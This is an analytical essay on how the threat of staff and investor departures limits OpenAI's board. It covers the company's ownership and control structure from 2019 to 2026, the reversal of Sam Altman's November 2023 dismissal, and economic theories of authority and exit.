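# How employee and investor threats to leave limit the OpenAI board's power

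## OpenAI's governing structure and its shareholders, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and those directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, under an earlier form of this arrangement, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days, although nobody had outvoted the directors. People have disputed ever since how much the directors' legal power matters when employees and investors can leave. The answer depends partly on who votes for the directors and how much of the company each shareholder owns.

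### The 2019 design

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to the founding papers it filed with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017), it was a "non-stock corporation", so it had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. The directors chose their own successors. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how the board then moved the business and all its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

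The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Microsoft, which eventually committed up to $13 billion, held 49% and had no seat on the board. The other 51% belonged to a holding company in which the nonprofit, employees and other investors had interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, cites 2023 press reports that put the nonprofit's stake at only about 2%. The nonprofit thus had complete control but almost none of the equity, apart from its claim on profits above the caps.

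Instead of shares, employees received profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits. PPUs gave them no say over the board, because only the nonprofit's directors could elect or remove directors.

OpenAI warned its investors in writing that they might lose everything and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's duty to its mission, to ensure that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity, came before any duty to make a profit. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors appear to have had no legal obligation to investors that could have constrained them.

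### The board of November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board on the morning of 17 November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

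The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, as the article *Non-profit motives* explained that month. The board had six members, so four votes were enough. The same directors ran the subsidiary through the nonprofit, so they could also dismiss its chief executive. Investors and employees had no vote. Microsoft, with 49% of the company, heard of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of that point.

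### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give most of this up. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a significant stake but lose control. Investors influenced the plan. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to allow the change. After talks with their offices, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. It removed the profit caps and gave every holder, including PPU holders, ordinary stock. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

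A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Delaware law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each. If they are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome, their decision stands unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors balance these interests. OpenAI Group's stated public benefit is the same as the Foundation's mission, and on safety and security its directors may consider only that mission.

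The Foundation's control rests on a special class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. A single Class N share carries a majority of the votes in any election of directors. Class N is separate from the Foundation's ordinary stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two critics of the restructuring, urge prospective investors to notice this. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to choose the board either.

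OpenAI's public summary mentions only the Foundation's right to replace directors, but Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation provides a second way to remove them. As Fried and Reiter read it, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation's hands can remove up to one-third of the full board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain, citing the same article, appears to count the Foundation's ordinary shares in the vote as well, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

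Not For Private Gain argues that any shareholder power to remove directors, the second route, weakens the Foundation, because shareholders could remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has little effect, since the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with someone of its own choosing. Their view is more convincing, and the ownership stakes support it. If votes followed ownership at the closing, Microsoft held 27 of the 74 percentage points outside the Foundation, more than a third, so the other holders could not remove anyone without its support. The power also does not extend to the Foundation's own board, which still chooses its own successors.

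### Who owns what

The table shows the stakes before the recapitalization and at its closing. The closing stakes are from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The two columns of percentages are not directly comparable, because the caps limited what the earlier stakes could earn.

| Holder | Before October 2025 | At closing, 28 October 2025 | Power over the company's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant | Appoints all of them and can remove any |
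| Microsoft | 49%, capped | About 27% | A vote on removal only |
| Current and former employees, other investors | The remainder, capped | 47% | A vote on removal only |

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed. OpenAI does not report how the 47% held by employees and outside investors is split between them, so the employees' share of the votes is unknown.

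These percentages have probably fallen since the closing, the only date for which OpenAI gives them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still used 26% for the Foundation that November. Any sale of new shares lowers the percentage of everyone who does not buy. If new investors took 10% of the enlarged company, for example, the Foundation would drop from 26% to 23.4%. By June 2026, when OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, its valuation had reached $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI would have to give newer figures for its largest holders in a public prospectus.

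### What the attorneys general added

The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to their agreement not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit (California Attorney General, 2025), and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists a largely matching set. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

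Several conditions protect the Foundation's control of the company. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company may not change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or change its charter in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. It also needs approval, with narrow exceptions, to create new stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to changing control of the company, changing its mission, weakening the Class N stock, or moving either organization's headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, though not a veto.

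The most important addition to the board's day-to-day power involves the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, to which the company must by contract give an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The directors can therefore overrule management without dismissing anyone, and a blocked release may provoke staff less than the loss of their chief executive did. The exact limits of the power are hard to judge because they are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain called on it to do so. The same critics doubt that part-time directors can use the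 power well without full-time staff of their own.

The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the technology, services and employee time that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The remaining conditions are supervisory. Independent directors must form a majority of the company's board, at least two Foundation directors must be off that board within a year, and the company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission. The first report was nearly due when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September.

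Commentators disagree about whether these changes left the board stronger or weaker than in 2023. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a significant downgrade because the nonprofit used to manage the whole business and was promised a role in governing AGI, and it now has vetoes, appointment powers and a safety committee. Fried and Reiter find the old and new structures very similar because the same self-appointed people remain in charge and investors still cannot dismiss them. Fried and Reiter seem right about the power to replace the chief executive, which the board used in 2023. That power now formally belongs to the company's board, but the Foundation chooses that board.

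Both accounts point to one change that is relevant to any repeat of 2023. The attorneys general can in principle intervene if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, company directors who act against the mission. A board that gave in to a threatened walkout might later have to justify itself to both attorneys general. However, no condition requires employees to stay, investors to put in more money or suppliers to keep running their machines for OpenAI.

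### The present board

The Foundation's board has eleven members: Bret Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano. Vélez and Vince, both finance executives, joined in July 2026, and Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined that September. Nine members also sit on the company's board. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano attend that board's meetings as non-voting observers. Only D'Angelo has served continuously since before Altman's 2023 dismissal.

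Critics regard the overlap between the two boards as the structure's weak point. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review from October 2026, grants that Christiano's appointment met the attorneys general's minimum but calls the board "overwhelmingly conflicted". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the potential profits. The objection has force because a director of the Foundation owes loyalty to the mission alone, while the same person, as a director of the company, must weigh shareholders' returns on everything except safety and security. Critics less often mention that the overlap also leaves the company's directors largely responsible for disciplining themselves.

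### Employees, investors and suppliers

Three groups can withdraw something OpenAI needs, although none of them appoints a director. Employees can withdraw their labour. Investors can withhold further money, though they cannot simply take out what they have already invested. Suppliers can withdraw compute, the chips and data centres OpenAI uses to train and run its models.

Many OpenAI employees own shares in the company, so they can gain or lose from a board decision both as workers and as investors. Microsoft is a large shareholder and supplier, and it has come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

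OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and about 700 of them signed the letter threatening to leave. By 2026 the workforce had grown to about 4,500, according to Wikipedia's *OpenAI* article. The same proportion of staff would now be roughly 4,100 people.

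## How the board's dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed in November 2023

The employees' letter responded to a decision four directors had made in private. For two years outsiders knew the episode mainly through leaks and competing public statements. Much more came out in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accuses Altman and Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony in the spring of 2026. The witnesses agree on most of what happened and in what order, though they were describing events more than a year in the past and several had money or a reputation at stake.

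### The case against Altman

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that he waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

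Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people they concerned, and he knew of no director who had done so. Murati stood by her criticisms in recorded testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

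The outside directors had grievances of their own. Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley was more specific. In deposition excerpts published by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed that six incidents had contributed. Four concerned safety:

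- Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the company's safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, a claim they came to doubt.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that board's review.
- He claimed that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no review.

The remaining two were his failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release and his false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

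On 16 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive (Field 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). The vote was 4-0. The directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled either man's personnel file, or asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views, according to a live blog's account of Toner's trial testimony (Field and Lopatto 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

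### Friday 17 November

The directors told Altman of his dismissal around midday, shortly before they announced it. According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog summary of his testimony, Altman said the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and declined to explain further. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. The public announcement gave the same reason, without examples.

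The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, then resigned too. By the next morning Brockman had said publicly that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried to learn more from the directors but got no clear answers. He later called the affair "amateur city" on the witness stand (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

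OpenAI's remaining executives also knew little about why the board had dismissed Altman. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The directors did not resign.

### "Consistent with the mission"

In another exchange with the directors, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner gave the now notorious reply that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly. The employees' letter quoted the remark as something the board had told the leadership team, without naming her. Both accounts come from people who had signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but they agree closely, and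 Sutskever had been on the board's side with Toner during the exchange.

Toner's remark is defensible as a statement of the directors' duties, because the company's survival mattered only as far as it served the mission. A board that would never accept the company's collapse also has no way to resist employees who can cause it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but his answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

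Toner's reply to worried executives did the board great harm. People who had joined OpenAI to carry out the mission heard that a director could accept the loss of their work. Toner does not seem to have wanted this, because within a day or so she was discussing a way to keep the company running under different leaders.

### The weekend of 18 and 19 November

That alternative was for Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on Saturday, or Sunday at the latest, but did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Sutskever remembered them as excited about the idea but worried about practical obstacles, which ended the talks very quickly. He was "very unhappy"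 with the plan, but said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Field and Lopatto report that Toner testified it was worth considering among a set of difficult options.

The merger talks show that the directors thought the organization could be saved without bringing Altman back. They also show that the board had prepared few alternatives, since it was looking for new leadership, and possibly a new owner, a day after dismissing him.

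McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Investors lobbied for Altman's return, and the directors opened talks with him. By Saturday evening, reporters wrote that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but no agreement followed.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The two sides could not agree on who would sit on the board afterwards. In text messages shown at the trial and described by Field, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. Murati, still interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman, and she said D'Angelo knew this.

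The other directors did not accept this. The board declared that it stood firmly by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign the declaration. When Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, she replied that they were "directionally very bad". The directors wanted a new chief executive that night and chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

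In the same exchange, Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors a letter from the employees. Murati thought it would make no difference. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", as long as Altman did not have his hand on AGI. She was describing other people's thinking during the dispute, but she had just been in the room with them. Her message suggests that the directors had already considered a mass departure and decided to accept the risk.

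### Monday 20 November: the Microsoft offer and the staff letter

After Shear's appointment, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft, which The Information reported at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time. At 6:49 a.m. that day, it reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and that Sutskever was among those who had signed the threat (*OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, 2023).

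The employees told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its decision two days later to replace Murati, which they considered against the company's interests. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces their three demands: that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

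The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs, but added that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who was on the board, also signed, and so called for his own resignation.

Reports disagree about the number of signatures because it kept rising. The first reports, on Monday morning, gave 505, about two-thirds of the staff. Silicon Republic described a published copy with 599 names. Later that day *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a news report, put the total above 730. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the most exact figure, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of Monday. On Tuesday Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten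 to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725", probably from an earlier count. Field (2026) gives more than 750, which may include later signatures. The commonly quoted figure of 700 is therefore too low for the final total.

Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the directors were close to resigning. When he asked whether it was real this time, she pointed to Sutskever's signature. Sutskever had changed sides, but with Altman and Brockman gone the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him. At the end of Monday all three were refusing to resign.

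### The settlement

The three held out through most of Tuesday, during what an internal memo called "intense discussions". OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late that evening, San Francisco time, and Altman was chief executive again on 22 November. Sutskever voted for his reinstatement, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without regaining their board seats. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. Microsoft became a non-voting observer on the new board. In the statement OpenAI published on his return, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

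Taylor (2023) described the new board's work as stabilizing the company, recruiting further directors and improving governance. He intended to step away once that transition was over. He was still chair when he testified at the trial in May 2026.

### What each source of pressure did

Investors acted early but achieved little by themselves. Starting on Saturday, venture capital firms including Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital pushed for Altman's return. By then, the dismissal had put a pending share sale in doubt. The directors appointed Shear anyway. At 9:33 on Monday morning, almost three hours after its report on the staff letter, The Information reported only that investors still had hope.

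Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Courthouse News quotes him as saying he "wanted to hang on to the band". People inside OpenAI also feared that employees would scatter. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Microsoft's assurance of jobs, which the employees cited in their letter, made their threat to leave easier to believe.

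According to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, Nadella denies demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledges an offer of up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. His denial can be true and still understate his role. If Altman's text to Murati was accurate, Nadella had joined Altman in rejecting a proposed board on Sunday, before the job offer or the letter became public.

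Nadella also had a say in who the new directors would be. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread in which he, Scott, Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed candidates. Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no." Nadella opposed her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire also reports his testimony that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024.

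Sutskever's testimony ties the reversal most closely to the staff's threat to leave. He told the lawyers that he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He said in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". At the trial he called his change of side "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He said he had not worried about losing his own equity, although an executive's message from that weekend implies that his vested stake was worth about $4 billion. Murati also testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to the Verge's live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

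The directors made this worse by not explaining themselves. They had six incidents to cite and a 52-page memo, but gave the public only one phrase. Employees heard from Altman and Brockman that there had been a coup, and almost nothing from the board to contradict it. Murati told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own support could decide it.

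### Competing explanations of the reversal

One explanation is that the exit threats decided the matter, and the order of events supports it. The directors held out through the executives' ultimatum, pressure from investors and a weekend of negotiation, then settled less than two days after the letter became public. Murati's text about directors who did not care if everyone quit and Toner's remark about the mission count against this view. But both came before the directors had a letter from nearly the whole staff and a large company was ready to hire everyone who had signed it.

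Another explanation, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Murati objected in her testimony that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". On this view, the board might have kept most of the staff if it had published an explanation, secured a committed successor and warned Microsoft.

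However, it would have been hard for the directors to prepare this way in secret. Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and each additional person the directors consulted might have told him. Better reasons might not have been enough either. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, and Murati, who supplied much of its evidence, were the insiders who knew most about the case against Altman. Murati had also heard the directors' full reasons that Sunday. Yet both signed the letter, and both said they wanted him back partly because the company was otherwise likely to collapse. By Monday, agreeing with the board's criticisms was no longer enough reason to stand by its decision. Poor preparation probably made the revolt nearly unanimous, but the directors gave in because employees threatened to leave.

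The outcome can also be seen as a compromise in which the directors won something. The employees had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, an outside law firm examined Altman's conduct, and Microsoft got no vote on the board. The nonprofit kept legal control of the company, and directors chosen in the negotiation took over a board that might otherwise have had no staff to oversee.

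Most of these gains were short-lived. In March 2024 WilmerHale concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board after less than four months off it. No written report came out, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that this concerned her more than anything else about the aftermath, as Robertson and colleagues report. McCauley had doubted from the start that Taylor could be impartial. Altman had proposed him for the board before, and she recalled that Taylor had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict, according to Heath. Still, the concessions let the departing directors leave on better terms than the employees' letter had offered.

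## Formal control, real authority and the limit set by others' freedom to leave

The four directors who dismissed Altman had formal control, meaning the legal right to decide. But they turned out to lack real authority, the ability to make decisions that last. Economists have explained the gap between the two in several ways, with different implications for a company whose main asset is its staff.

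### Knowing enough to overrule

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attribute the gap between formal and real authority to information. In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to decide, and an agent, such as a chief executive, looks for projects and proposes them. Their interests partly differ, and each must put in effort to learn what a project would bring. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent then effectively controls the decision, even though the principal could have overruled him.

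Suppose a board is well informed on 20% of questions and the chief executive on 80%, independently of each other. The board makes its own choice 20% of the time. The chief executive's proposal goes through 64% of the time (80% of the remaining 80%), and in the last 16% neither knows enough to act. The board can make more of the decisions itself by studying more questions, but managers who expect to be overruled put less work into finding good projects.

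Part-time directors of a highly technical company can therefore be expected to approve most of what management brings them. This fits OpenAI before November 2023, when several of the directors' complaints were about information Altman had not given them or had given them inaccurately. It does not fit what happened next, when the directors got information from Sutskever's memo, overruled management and still lost. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because the principal never makes a choice in it that leaves the agent worse off than having no project. They add that quitting becomes important when the principal's preferred choice would hurt the agent badly.

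They also quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1951 that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance", the set of instructions the worker is willing to follow. A board can have every right to give an order outside that area and still find that nobody carries it out.

### Leaving and speaking up

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman gave the two options open to dissatisfied members of an organization the names now usually used: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change it. In a later essay with the same main title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) revised two of the book's assumptions. He had treated voice as a chore, but now thought people sometimes value taking part for its own sake, especially when the public interest is at stake. Customers stop buying food that has lost its taste, for example,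 but they protest about a health hazard. He had also assumed that people lost nothing by leaving unless loyalty held them back. But a firm that has spent time and money training a specialized supplier loses that investment if it leaves, and the supplier may lose too.

Both revisions apply to OpenAI. Employees who joined for the mission have more reason to protest than those who see their work only as a job. Microsoft and OpenAI have adapted to each other for years, so neither can leave easily.

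The staff letter of November 2023 was voice backed by a threat of exit. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, models how the two combine. A leader sets a policy *x* between 0 and 1, which gives the members *x* and the leader 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they get *q*<sub>C</sub> and the leader gets *q*<sub>L</sub>. These add up to less than 1, so a departure wastes part of what the two sides could have shared. Unorganized members receive only enough to keep them from leaving, *x* = *q*<sub>C</sub>. Organized members can bargain, which also gets them half of what a departure would waste, so *x* = (1 + *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)/2.

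Suppose the staff could get 0.3 elsewhere and the board would be left with 0.1 if they quit. The staff get 0.3 if unorganized and 0.6 if organized. If the board could instead keep 0.5 without them, perhaps because it has replacements ready, organized staff get only 0.4. The board concedes less because it would lose less from their departure, and the staff have less reason to organize because doing so gains them 0.1 instead of 0.3.

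Nobody leaves in this model, because the leader always concedes just enough. Altman's statement that OpenAI had not lost a single employee is therefore no evidence that the threat was empty. But Gehlbach assumes that the members are identical, that they can organize whenever they would benefit, and that everyone knows what everyone else wants. OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not know what the staff wanted, and might not have dismissed Altman if they had.

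### Owning assets and keeping people

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define a firm as the assets its owners control. In their model, an owner's only right is to keep other people from using an asset. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell a person's skills. Power over people therefore has to be indirect. Employees who need a machine, a building or a client list to be productive will try to please whoever can shut them out of it.

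Hart and Moore use the example of a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer to show that a worker adapts to the wishes of whoever controls the asset he needs. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer and useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later share the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. His third is only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef shares the 240 only with the customer. His half is 120, so he learns the cuisine.

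The result depends on the chef having no other yacht to work on, whereas AI researchers can move to rival laboratories, which have their own computers and want the same skills. For a company whose main asset is its staff, the theory implies that owners have power only to the extent that they own something the staff cannot find elsewhere. At OpenAI that would be the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code and guaranteed access to compute.

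Hart and Moore also point out that an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the others, while a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors thought they could dismiss Altman and keep everyone else, as an employer can. The staff letter put them in the customer's position, where they could have either everyone, including Altman, or almost no one.

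Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that the theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection has some force here because the owner at the top of OpenAI is a nonprofit whose directors have no claim on its profits. Hart and Moore separate the right to control an asset from the right to its profits, and the Foundation's Class N stock clearly carries control without a right to profits. In their model, though, owners also hold out for a share of the gains. Directors who gain nothing personally from holding out need another reason, such as belief in the mission.

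Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales start from resources that no one can own. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that access to a critical resource is a source of power, and that it can work better than ownership because people benefit from access only if they make the right investment in using it. The resource may be a machine, an idea or a talented person. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), also by Rajan and Zingales, illustrates this with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

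*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) uses another example to show why the chain of command matters. A watchmaker with a superior technique can produce 1 unit alone. Employees who copy the technique can produce 0.75 each, and the town has room for only one watchmaking business. If two employees both work directly under the watchmaker, neither can take the other along, and one who leaves alone will lose to the watchmaker because he produces less. If the junior employee instead works under the senior one and has learned to work only with him, they leave together, produce 1.5 and put the watchmaker out of business. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore did something similar when they left Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel, taking knowledge and employees with them.

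OpenAI's staff worked under Altman and his executives, and hardly anyone worked with the board. Rajan and Zingales draw a lesson from Saatchi that also applies to OpenAI's board. Saatchi's directors gave up power by leaving management to decide who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, and they should have concerned themselves with those matters much earlier.

This theory predicts the events of 2023 best, but it does not make ownership irrelevant. Rajan and Zingales thought that easy finance had made physical assets less special, since a departing team could raise money and buy its own. Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff that kind of backing over a weekend. But few companies could have made such an offer, because training a leading model takes chips and data centres on an enormous scale. Owning compute still brings the kind of power Hart and Moore describe, and OpenAI's suppliers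 hold much of that power.

### The argument for a ceiling

Together these theories support a general claim, that OpenAI's board has a ceiling on its power. The ceiling is the point beyond which a lawful decision would cost the board more, by its own aims, than reversing it, because others would leave. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The board values what the company can do.
2. Other people can withdraw a large part of that capability.
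3. They would rather withdraw it than accept the board's decision.
4. The board knows this.
5. The board will therefore not carry the decision through.

The first premise is open to question. The Foundation's purpose is its mission, and a capable company serves that mission only if the people in charge use the capability well. Directors who distrust a chief executive deeply enough may regard the company as a danger under him, a possibility Toner took seriously in her remark about the mission. Such directors can still value the company, but less so under the leader they want to remove.

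A board can answer the second premise by pointing out that employees who resign do not take the weights, the code or the cash with them, and that the board can refuse them access to all of it. Investors also cannot take back money the company has already spent. But employees can withdraw their future work and their unwritten know-how, and without these a company that owns an excellent model may be unable to build the next one. The argument requires these to be a large part of what the company depends on, but not all of it.

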